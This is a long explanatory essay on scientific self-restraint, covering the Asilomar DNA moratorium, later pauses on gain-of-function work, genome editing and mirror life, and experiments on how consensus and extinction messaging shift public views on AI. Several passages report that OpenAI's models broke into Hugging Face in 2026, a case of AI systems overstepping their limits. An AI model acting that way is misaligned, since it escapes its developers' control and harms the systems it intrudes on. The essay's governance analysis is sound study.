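At first, only a few laboratories had the skill to make recombinant DNA. Then Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanley Cohen of Stanford developed a much easier method, using an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends. Boyer described it in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal research meeting in New Hampshire, where someone in the audience exclaimed, "Now we can combine any DNA."

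Two participants asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning the attendees voted to send a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, to set up a committee. A smaller majority voted to publish the letter, and *Science* printed it in September.

The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee. He and six colleagues, including James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, met for a single day in April 1974. Norton Zinder told the others that if they had "any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments. In July they did so. They asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

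- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where the strain did not already have it;
- linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria or other cells.

The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. Its members were giving up experiments that they or their close colleagues wanted to do, whereas most people who signed the 2023 AI pause letter had no large training run to stop.

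Some biologists were already doing the experiments on the list. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama promised to stop his, and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions. Others were irritated. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, wished the committee had presented its statement "less pompously".

### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists, lawyers and officials met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg had chosen the guests, about 60 of them from outside the United States. Sixteen journalists also came, after agreeing to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

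Many participants feared that strangers from another specialty would restrict their work. One working group proposed an elaborate system for classifying experiments by risk. Another thought existing rules for tumour viruses would be enough for most experiments, but one of its members, Andrew Lewis, disagreed and wanted scientists to wait for safer carriers of the DNA. Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium, now wanted to end it without detailed restrictions, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

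Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, proposed "biological containment", which meant working with bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory if they escaped the physical barriers. A group of scientists stayed up that night and had a design for a safer virus by morning. Lewis's group then endorsed both physical and biological containment. This technical remedy allowed the scientists to agree to restart their research without agreeing on how large the risk was.

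On the third evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, alarmed his audience by explaining what might happen to scientists and universities if their experiments hurt someone. The organisers worked through the night on a statement that allowed most research to resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments and a continued ban on a few. Berg had hoped to avoid a formal vote, but the participants insisted on one. Only four or five opposed the statement, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Cohen complained that he could not support a text without seeing its final wording.

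An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the following day. The full guidelines came out in 1976, and scientists had to follow them to receive NIH money. The NIH did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978, after biologists had made large numbers of recombinant organisms without harm. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that by then most such experiments were unregulated and some were part of high-school courses.

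Some of the public still opposed the research after the agreement at Asilomar. Towns held angry meetings, opponents went to court, and members of Congress drafted bills, though none became law. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned the research for a time and then set up a review board made up mostly of nonscientists.

### Why almost everyone complied

*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), the fullest assessment of the episode, concludes that scientists universally observed the moratorium and widely followed the later guidelines. Berg is a main source for the first claim and had reason to be proud of that compliance, so it may be safer to say that almost everyone observed the moratorium.

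Only a few hundred people could do the experiments, and many of them had met at the same conferences. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, thinks this made a voluntary agreement much easier to reach. The people asking for restraint were also among the most respected in the field. Three of the organisers, Berg, Brenner and David Baltimore, later won Nobel prizes. A young biologist who ignored them would have been defying the people who judged grant applications and job candidates.

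Most of the scientists worked at universities or public institutes, and the NIH paid for most of the research. That explains why they followed the guidelines, which were a condition of funding. It explains less well why they observed the moratorium, which nobody enforced. But the moratorium covered only a few kinds of experiment and had a conference at the end of it, so scientists gave up fairly little by waiting. Berg's committee had kept the list short partly so that others would accept it.

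Many participants wanted to reach agreement partly because they feared that politicians would otherwise write rules that would be worse informed and harder to change. Baltimore told them on the first morning that there was no one else to turn to if they could not reach a consensus.

Commercial interests were weak, but stronger than most participants knew. A few weeks before the conference, Berg learned that Stanford and the University of California had sought a patent on the Boyer–Cohen method. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) reports that Berg was horrified, because the news would have made the whole exercise look like a way to get rich quickly. He kept quiet about it. The patent eventually earned the universities and the inventors about $255 million, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025).

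When companies entered the field, they followed the guidelines more carefully than most universities, though they had no obligation to. Grace explains that they had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety. But Berg told her that the prospect of commercial products also made people lose interest in banning the research. Companies were willing to work under rules that let them continue. Nobody asked them to accept an open-ended halt, and they would have been much less likely to agree to one.

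### Was the danger real?

Scientists now widely agree that recombinant DNA research turned out to be fairly safe, so the conference prevented few, if any, accidents. The warning could still have been reasonable, because a small chance of a new epidemic can justify a short delay. Grace found that experts still disagree about whether the scientists of 1975 should have known the risk was low. Nobody knew then, for instance, that microbes in nature take up foreign DNA all the time.

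Grace also asks whether the rules would have worked if the danger had been real. They would probably have helped somewhat, but the weakened *E. coli* that scientists developed was hardier than they thought. The benefit also depends on how bad one failure would be. Suppose that organisms escape about once a month and the rules halve that rate. The rules would halve the harm if the organisms cause stomach aches, but if the first escape would destroy civilisation, they would delay that by only about a month.

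Grace leaves open whether the scientists would have stopped altogether if the evidence had looked worse. They did prohibit a few experiments, which suggests they could have prohibited more. But they wanted to get back to work, many of them disliked any limit on science, and several noticed that people tended to see the risks in everyone's experiments except their own. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own research had been at stake.

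The July 1974 call for a pause had a clearer effect on scientists' conduct than on safety. Scientists stopped experiments they were able and eager to do, including some already under way, because respected colleagues had asked them to. Without the call, most of those experiments would presumably have gone ahead that year. Few other statements by scientists have so visibly changed what happened. The episode also improved laboratory safety in general. Many newcomers to the field were biochemists who, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* puts it, treated viruses "more as chemical reagents" than as living hazards, and the Asilomar conference forced them to learn better habits.

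### What the organisers left off the agenda

Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of people and the use of the technology for weapons. Critics have objected ever since. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, complained that the participants considered only the hazards of experiments they wanted to do, and ignored commercial and military uses. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter saying that biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own and that the public should take part. The conference did not formally discuss the letter.

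Critics also suspect that the main purpose was to keep outsiders from regulating the research, and Grace reports that participants also describe this as a major motive. The organisers refused to publish one working group's dissent at length alongside their recommendations, which Krimsky attributes to fear that visible disagreement would invite others to take control. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's lasting legacy is this model of scientists governing themselves, more than any specific rule.

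Berg and Baltimore replied that the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. The participants knew how to estimate whether a bacterium would survive in a sewer, but they had no special authority on eugenics and no control over armies. They probably wouldn't have agreed on anything if they had tried to settle every issue in four days. The reply convincingly explains why they reached agreement, but it does not show that the questions they settled were the most important ones.

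On weapons, the organisers relied on the Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries had signed in 1972. Baltimore later said they had believed "somewhat naively" that everyone would obey it (quoted in Jacobsen, 2026, *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War*). The Soviet Union was breaking it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to build a large secret programme to between 1969 and 1971. Its scientists were to use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and some biologists promoted the military uses of the new methods to get the methods introduced at all.

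Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, and Cobb writes that members of the delegation were involved in the Soviet biological weapons programme. At the end of the meeting, one of the five said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

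A debate about weapons at Asilomar would hardly have stopped a programme that the Soviet leadership had already approved, but the case shows the limits of a shared norm. Western biologists could see whether their colleagues were keeping to the moratorium because they read each other's papers and visited each other's laboratories. They could not check on a military institute in the same way, and the Convention did not provide for inspections.

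### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at Asilomar. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* notes that the organisers chose the place deliberately. The participants produced 23 principles, including that AI developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety and should plan carefully for advanced AI. The institute included only principles that at least 90% of the participants supported.

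The organisers borrowed the setting, the gathering of leading researchers and the aim of a broad agreement, but not the parts that had changed behaviour in 1974 and 1975. The principles named no experiment that anyone should stop, and no funder made its grants conditional on them. Quartz suggests that AI still needs a field-wide agreement, like the one the biologists had, on which research is hazardous and how to limit it. By the time of its pause letter, the institute itself thought that laboratories were not following the principles.

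Two Canadian academics, Blue and Hogan, are wary of the model. They point out that people often praise it for promoting expert consensus and containing public controversy, and that many signers of the AI principles were wealthy and powerful. General principles agreed among experts may be convenient for a company that wants to avoid public control.

Berg doubted that scientists could easily repeat what he had done. He wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most recombinant DNA researchers in the 1970s worked in public institutions, which left them free to meet and speak their minds, whereas economic self-interest now complicated many issues in science. He later told Grace that publicly funded scientists need to find common cause with the public before commercial interests become involved. Quartz applied his remark to today's AI companies, noting that most AI scientists work for private firms and that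 OpenAI cited competition as a reason for not disclosing how it had trained GPT-4. Berg, who died in February 2023, was not writing about those companies himself.

The comparison with AI holds up well, although a frontier developer that pauses could lose customers, staff and investors to a rival, while a biologist who paused in 1974 lost only some time and perhaps a discovery. Companies in the 1970s followed the guidelines because compliance cost less than an accident or a lawsuit. AI companies may accept safety rules for the same reason, but slowing development would mean delaying the product itself.

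### Later pauses in biology

Biologists have tried to repeat the success of 1974 several times, with weaker results. In 2011 two teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, though it rarely passed from one person to another. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced a 60-day pause in such work, which ended up lasting about a year. The two teams had already done their main experiments before the pause began, and both papers were published during it.

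In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the American government stopped funding some "gain-of-function" research, which can make a virus more infectious or more deadly. The pause applied to influenza and to the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for risky projects. Officials could enforce the pause only on researchers who depended on government funding. Scientists never reached an agreement like Berg's. President Trump ordered another funding pause in 2025.

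Human genome editing was harder still to limit. By 2013 researchers had a precise new tool, CRISPR, that made it possible to change an embryo's DNA, and the child would pass those changes on to later generations. Scientists publicly called for restraint in 2015, and that December an international summit declared it irresponsible to proceed until the safety problems were solved and there was broad agreement in society. The 2025 statement on superintelligence uses almost the same two conditions.

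In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, calls this a failure of governance. Other researchers knew about the project and did not stop it. He also broke Chinese regulations, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

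The reaction suggests that the norm existed even though He had broken it. Scientists around the world condemned him, and no leading scientific body defended what he had done. But when a group of prominent scientists called for a formal global moratorium in 2019, others thought it unnecessary or unhelpful. The national academies and the World Health Organization later published conditions and oversight measures without strictly recommending a moratorium. Vermeer attributes the disagreement partly to ethics. In 1975 the scientists could ask only whether an experiment was safe, but people debating inherited changes must also consider whether anyone should make them.

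He Jiankui's breach directly affected a few children. A single defector could do far more damage if the danger were an epidemic or an uncontrollable AI system, so a norm that most people respect would not be enough.

The most recent warning came much earlier in a technology's development. Many molecules in living things have a "handedness", like a left or right glove. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating "mirror" bacteria from molecules of the opposite hand, because the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise them. They asked researchers not to make such organisms and funders not to pay for the work unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. Some of the signers had worked towards mirror cells and gave up that goal.

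Two months later, about 300 people met at Asilomar for the 50th anniversary of the conference, and mirror life was one of their main subjects. Cobb, who attended, reports that they could not agree on a common document, even within each of their five themes. Instead, they published 27 "entreaties", each supported by at least a tenth of the participants. One of the aims was to reject the idea that mirror life is inevitable.

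The warning has therefore changed some scientists' plans and brought the subject up for discussion, but its wider effect is hard to judge. Its signers thought in December 2024 that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so nobody would have made one by now even without the warning. They had the advantage of speaking before anyone was selling a product. Cobb argues that this early period is the time to decide whether to develop a technology, and that it has already passed for AI.

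### When do researchers restrain themselves?

One way to learn more from these cases is to compare many of them. During a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, looked for occasions when scientists or companies had coordinated to reduce a danger to other people with little government involvement. Loke collected 20 leads, spent an hour or two on each and scored them on three criteria: whether private actors led the effort, whether the risk fell on outsiders and whether it involved a technology. Six cases were similar enough to AI and well enough documented to study further:

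- the physicists who tried to keep fission research secret in 1939 and 1940;
- the Asilomar conference of 1975;
- biology journals that tried to restrict dangerous publications after the anthrax attacks of 2001;
- manufacturers of synthetic DNA that agreed to screen orders and customers;
- the wider community of synthetic biologists;
- nanotechnology researchers.

Loke judged the first two the most successful, the journals only slightly or moderately successful, and the last two unsuccessful. Self-governance seemed more likely when people could see the danger, the government looked ready to step in, the field was small, and both eminent scientists and "gatekeepers" who could shut others out supported it. The gatekeepers at Asilomar were journals and funders. For synthetic DNA they were large drug companies, which pressed their suppliers to screen orders. Four of those suppliers controlled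 about 80% of the market.

Loke acknowledges that the scores are subjective and that the six cases are few and mostly from biology. Loke also searched for efforts that people had made, so the study cannot measure how often researchers saw a danger and did nothing. Still, across the cases, governments usually turned rules written by scientists or companies into official ones, although the American government's guidance on synthetic DNA was weaker than both of the industry's own standards.

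Most of Loke's five factors apply to frontier AI, at least in part. The danger has been easier to see since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Governments have threatened to regulate AI. Only a few companies train the most capable models, though they employ thousands of people and many other groups build slightly weaker ones. Hinton and Bengio are as eminent in AI as Berg was in biology, and LeCun's dissent is no more damaging than Watson's was.

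AI lacks a strong gatekeeper. Public agencies do not pay for most frontier training runs, and developers do not need a journal's approval to release a model. Chip suppliers, cloud providers or large customers could perhaps play that role, but they profit when AI companies grow.

Vermeer compared AI with four technologies: nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them because influential people had already proposed copying how governments or scientists managed them, and because they differ from one another. The table gives his ratings, and its final column is based on his discussion of AI.

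| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but experts dispute how large |
| Civilian and military uses? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hard for newcomers to compete? | Yes | Less so over time | No | No | Yes |
| Physical things to control? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Chips, but not finished models |

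The "No" for genetic engineering is questionable, since the Soviet Union built a weapons programme around it. Vermeer treats biological weapons as a separate subject because a treaty bans them. He also contrasts a broad consensus about risk among the biologists with a lack of one in AI, but this overstates how much the biologists agreed, since several of the most famous people at Asilomar thought the danger was negligible.

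In the 1970s, Vermeer writes, American intelligence officials wanted to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad. They first tried to end government funding for academic research on encryption, and failed. They then tried to restrict the research under arms-export rules, which led to hearings in Congress. They did not start talks with academics until 1979, and those talks produced an agreement on limited security reviews. Over the next two decades the government relied on export controls instead, and the agreement broke down as businesses came to need encryption for banking and online trade. Determined users obtained strong encryption anyway, because software is easy to copy. American companies lost sales, and the weak versions they had built for export left security holes for years afterwards. Vermeer warns that attempts to control the spread of AI models could fail in the same way.

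The right comparison for AI depends on how dangerous it turns out to be and how hard it is to build. If it is very dangerous and needs scarce hardware, Vermeer thinks international controls like those for nuclear materials could work. If the risks are small, governments could leave most decisions to technical bodies, as they did with the Internet. If AI is dangerous but easy to build, he would look to genetic engineering, where trusted institutions helped scientists agree on rules.

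In 2024 Vermeer expected any moratorium on AI to fail without agreement on the risks, and noted that many signers of the pause letter had ignored it themselves. He said an incident that made the public "starkly aware" of catastrophic risks might change that. The breach at Hugging Face was a step in that direction, but it killed nobody. He thought that even after a worse incident, a pause would need organisations that developers trust to turn their agreement into rules. In 1975 the National Academy of Sciences and the NIH were ready to do that, and the NIH adopted the scientists' statement within a day.

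## Does hearing that experts agree change people's minds about AI?

The biologists at Asilomar mostly had to convince one another and a single funder. People who sign statements about AI also hope to convince the public. Most members of the public can't check the technical arguments themselves, so they may go by what experts seem to think. Psychologists have tested this idea many times with climate change, and found that people who learn how many scientists agree revise their estimate of that agreement a good deal, their own beliefs a little and their support for policy barely at all. Nobody appears to have published the same test for the dangers of AI, so the evidence on AI is indirect.

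### The gateway belief model

Perceived consensus is a person's estimate of the share of experts who hold a view, and it is often wrong. About 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) reports that 1,104 Americans, when asked for this figure, gave an average answer of 67%.

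They proposed that correcting this error opens a "gateway" to other changes. A message about expert agreement first raises people's estimate of how many experts agree. People then become more convinced that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and they worry about it more. These beliefs and worries in turn increase their support for action. The message contains no argument for any policy, so in this model it can affect support only through the earlier steps.

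Participants answered the same questions before and after the experiment. Compared with a control group, people who saw a message raised their estimate of the consensus by 12.8 points out of 100. For each extra point, belief that climate change is happening rose by 0.12 points and belief that humans cause it rose by 0.15. Worry rose by 0.07 directly, and by a little more because the two beliefs also increased it. A 12.8-point rise therefore adds about 1.5 points to the first belief, 1.9 to the second and 1.3 to worry. Given the model's estimates of how the beliefs and worry affect support for action, these increases together raise that support by about half a point out of 100.

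The model's best-known critic, Dan Kahan, questioned whether such a small effect on support mattered in practice. He also argued that the message had not significantly changed the key beliefs. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* that the message had changed those beliefs significantly, and that they had always expected its effect on support to be indirect.

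The same three researchers then ran a much larger experiment, reported in *The gateway belief model* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2019). They showed half of 6,301 Americans a sentence with the 97% figure, hidden among questions about unrelated subjects such as the Apple Watch. The other half sorted words. This time the message raised support directly, by 0.11 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.03 in the control group.

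*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) extended the research to 10,527 people on six continents. Telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change raised their estimates of the consensus in every country, but the researchers found weak evidence against any direct effect on support for public action.

The table gives the effects in both experiments as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of their answers.

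| Outcome | United States, 2019 | 27 countries, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.09 | 0.02 |

If you picked one American at random from each group in the 2019 experiment, the person who saw the message would have raised their estimate of the consensus by more than the other person about 73% of the time. Their support would have risen by more about 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

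The effects in the 27 countries may be smaller because the participants had less to learn. They were mostly graduates, recruited through social media, and their average guess at the share of experts who agree was already 85%. But support for policy changed least in both experiments. This fits earlier research, in which one of two meta-analyses found that messages about expert agreement had no effect on support for action.

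The researchers randomly assigned who saw the message, so they can be confident that it caused the changes in the table. They have less evidence for the chain itself, in which perceived consensus causes the other changes, because they could not randomly assign whose perceived consensus or worry would rise. People who took the message seriously may have revised all their answers at once.

In both of the large experiments, right-leaning participants raised their estimates of the consensus slightly more than left-leaning ones, probably because they started lower. This counters the fear that these messages would make people on the political right hold more firmly to their existing views. That would matter to AI campaigners who want support from both American parties.

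### From beliefs to behaviour

Most of these experiments measure only what people say, but a Czech experiment on COVID-19 vaccines is a rare exception. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, first surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors and found that about 90% trusted the vaccines and intended to get vaccinated. Members of the public most often guessed 50%.

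In March 2021 the researchers showed a random half of 2,101 Czech adults three simple charts of the doctors' answers. Two weeks later, this group's estimates of the doctors' views were 5 to 6 percentage points higher than the control group's. By July, when every adult could get a vaccine, the group was also about 4 points more likely to have had one. The gap lasted until the study ended in November. Between 70% and 75% of the control group had been vaccinated by then, so seeing the charts led roughly one in seven of the people who would otherwise have stayed unvaccinated to get a vaccine. The researchers checked many of the participants' vaccination reports against official certificates.

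This effect did not shrink between belief and action, as the climate effects did. The decision to get vaccinated was unusually simple, since the vaccine was free and people could see what their doctors had chosen for themselves. Someone who becomes worried about AI has no such obvious next step.

The result may also depend on timing. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* (Czarnek and Kossowska, 2024) describes similar experiments in Poland in December 2021 and June 2022, when vaccines had long been freely available. The message raised perceived consensus, and in one experiment the effect lasted at least a week. But it had no significant effect on attitudes to the vaccine or intentions to get it. Many of the Poles who were still unvaccinated had presumably made up their minds. If so, a message about AI should work better before people have taken sides.

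The Polish research also gives reason to be cautious about polls. In a separate survey, Czarnek and Kossowska found a correlation of about 0.7 between perceived consensus and belief that the vaccines worked, which is very strong for a survey of attitudes. Yet raising perceived consensus did not raise that belief. People who already trust a vaccine may assume that experts trust it too. Similarly, if a poll found that people who think AI experts are worried are also worried themselves, the reason may be that they assume experts share their view.

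### Experiments on AI

The closest published equivalent for AI concerns its benefits. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments, for which researchers from three American universities recorded their plans in advance. Messages about scientific agreement made people think scientists agreed more, which led to more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope. These changes in turn increased people's support for AI research and their willingness to raise awareness of it.

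The messages' indirect effect through beliefs was stronger among people who doubted that scientists can work together effectively, and their indirect effect through hope was stronger among people who thought scientists can. Like the half-point effect in the first climate study, these results do not establish that the messages made a large difference overall, but they do suggest that the gateway model can apply to AI. Developers could use it as easily as their critics, by publicising what experts agree AI will do for medicine or science.

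Researchers could test a warning in the same way by telling a random half of a sample what share of AI experts consider some danger serious, then comparing the two halves' beliefs, worry and support for particular rules. They would also need to ask participants beforehand what share they expected, because a consensus message can correct an underestimate but would add little if the public already thinks that most AI experts are alarmed.

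Two smaller studies tested arguments about the danger of AI instead. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote about superintelligence. A physicist then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. The event lasted about an hour and drew about 180 people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of the 89 who completed surveys before and after.

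The 89 people estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this makes the change look bigger than it was, because they chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The average rose by about 6 points, to 56.9%. Fifty-four people did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

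| Earlier familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern resembles the climate results, where people who had not heard the message before changed their estimates most. But only nine newcomers raised their answers and only two experts lowered theirs. The study had no control group or one-month follow-up, and Soares is one of its two authors. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have given the answer they thought was expected after an hour in that room.

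The attendees also rated the sentence from the 2023 extinction statement. The share who agreed with it rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Because nearly all of them agreed at the start, these results can't show whether such a sentence would persuade people who don't already agree.

Field tried to change AI experts' minds in the survey of 111 people that found two opposing views of AI. Each expert rated nine statements, read one of four short texts and rated the statements again. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extreme risks.

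Readers became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They found Russell's text the most convincing. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so Field could have detected only large differences between the texts. Still, experts who have followed a debate for years would probably change their minds less than newcomers after five minutes of reading.

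### Do warnings of extinction mobilise people?

Even a message that changes beliefs may not lead anyone to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of leading with extinction. They work for organisations that campaign or advise on public policy, and they want to build public demand for regulation.

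Their argument starts with psychology. People avoid reminders of their own death and become defensive when they can't. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapidly accelerating AI seem unrealistic. They also remember and respond to information better when they can relate it to their own lives, which is hard with an AI takeover because nobody has lived through one.

Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" jumped when the extinction statement came out in May 2023, but remained rare. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when news outlets reported on the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

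An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Extinction came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth. Within the jobs and children themes, messages that appealed to consensus did worse than those that described a concrete risk.

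This is good evidence that extinction is a weaker opening than jobs, at least with the messages the researchers chose, but poor evidence that extinction messages don't work. Something had to rank last, however persuasive the messages were, and the researchers did not check whether anyone signed a petition or contacted a politician. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say on a theme, and a single unpopular message about an AI therapist accounted for most of the low score for mental health.

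The psychological explanations are plausible, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested them directly for AI. They also say their search data is limited because searches rise and fall with the news. Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of extinction risks, reports that people who know about the risk from AI often support far-reaching measures such as a government-mandated pause. This finding is also a correlation, and people who favour strict rules may be more likely to seek out warnings about AI.

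The test also took place nine months before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Campaigners who want to describe a loss of control can now point to a real event. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women, who used dials to record their reactions to messages about AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story that starts with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moves on to the Hugging Face breach, and ends with future catastrophes. The story appealed to all four groups. Focus groups are small, and these had no comparison group, but the result suggests that campaigners can mention catastrophe if they don't start with it.

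Trippenbach and colleagues hope that rules prompted by more immediate harms will also reduce larger ones. A law passed to protect children from chatbots could also require safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for harm, which would help with more dangerous systems. They admit that lawmakers might only set age limits.

The campaign against nuclear tests supports their view of what moves people, but the treaty that followed reduced fallout without ending the arms race. People who mobilise over chatbots and jobs may likewise get rules only about chatbots and jobs. Safety tests might also help with other dangers, but a coordinated slowdown seems less likely to follow.

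### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think instead that extinction messages do work, and that they draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Emily Bender and others made this complaint about both 2023 statements.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments to test whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from present harms. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part, according to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities. Participants read different accounts of AI's risks and then answered questions about their concerns. Those who had seen dramatic warnings remained highly concerned about present problems. Participants were consistently more concerned about bias, misinformation and job losses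 than about existential threats. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

These are the largest experiments on how people respond to warnings about AI, and they count heavily against the simplest version of the objection. People can worry about two things at once, but parliaments have limited time for debate and newspapers have limited space on the front page, so critics could accept the finding and still argue that lawmakers and journalists neglect present harms when famous scientists talk about extinction. Researchers would have to study legislation and news coverage to test that.

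The experiments also fit the message tests in one respect. If people already care more about present harms, that would help explain why they find messages about jobs more compelling.

### When experts disagree in public

Telling people that experts agree is less persuasive when they can also see disagreement. In 2002 the political strategist Frank Luntz advised Republicans to "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue" on global warming. Later experiments show that this tactic can work. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* reviews studies in which people lowered their estimates of the consensus after reading claims by sceptical organisations, watching a conspiracy video or seeing news reports that gave sceptics disproportionate coverage. van der Linden and colleagues cite experiments in which the consensus message persuaded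 people less when someone contested it.

Journalists can have the same effect without meaning to. Bartoš and colleagues suspect that Czechs underestimated doctors' trust in the vaccines partly because reporters, trying to be fair, quoted one supporter and one sceptic. Viewers who see one of each may reasonably guess that doctors are evenly divided.

Even agreement among a large majority of experts may not change people's minds. In the 27-country experiment, one group was told that 97% of climate experts agree humans are causing climate change and that 88% consider it a crisis. Adding the second figure did not make people more worried or more supportive of action. Most participants had already guessed it about right, which may fully explain the result. But the researchers also suggest that 88% might not have been high enough to convince people, because it drew attention to the other 12%.

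No measure of expert agreement on catastrophic risk from AI comes close to the 97% that scientists could cite to sceptics in the climate debate. Most of the experts in Field's survey thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but many also considered them overstated, so campaigners and their opponents could both quote the survey truthfully. Yann LeCun speaks for a real minority of AI researchers, and a journalist who leaves that minority out would mislead readers.

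The open letters have another weakness as consensus messages, because they don't report what percentage of experts agree, and sceptics can collect signatures too. AI researchers have no equivalent of the professional body that could survey all Czech doctors, though the surveys of conference authors are a start.

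## Does pressure from the public and from staff reach AI companies?

Almost two-thirds of Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so campaigners' harder task is to make companies respond to that opinion. Few people choose a candidate because of the pace of AI, and a company can ignore disapproval that has no consequences for it. The pressure that has changed companies' decisions came mostly from people who could withhold something the company needed, such as a building site or their own skilled work.

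### What Americans say about the pace

The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (*64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, Fortune, 2026). Democrats were more worried than Republicans, by 76% to 54%.

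About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Slightly fewer than half rated competing with China that highly, though it is President Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39% said neither, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% chose the Republicans.

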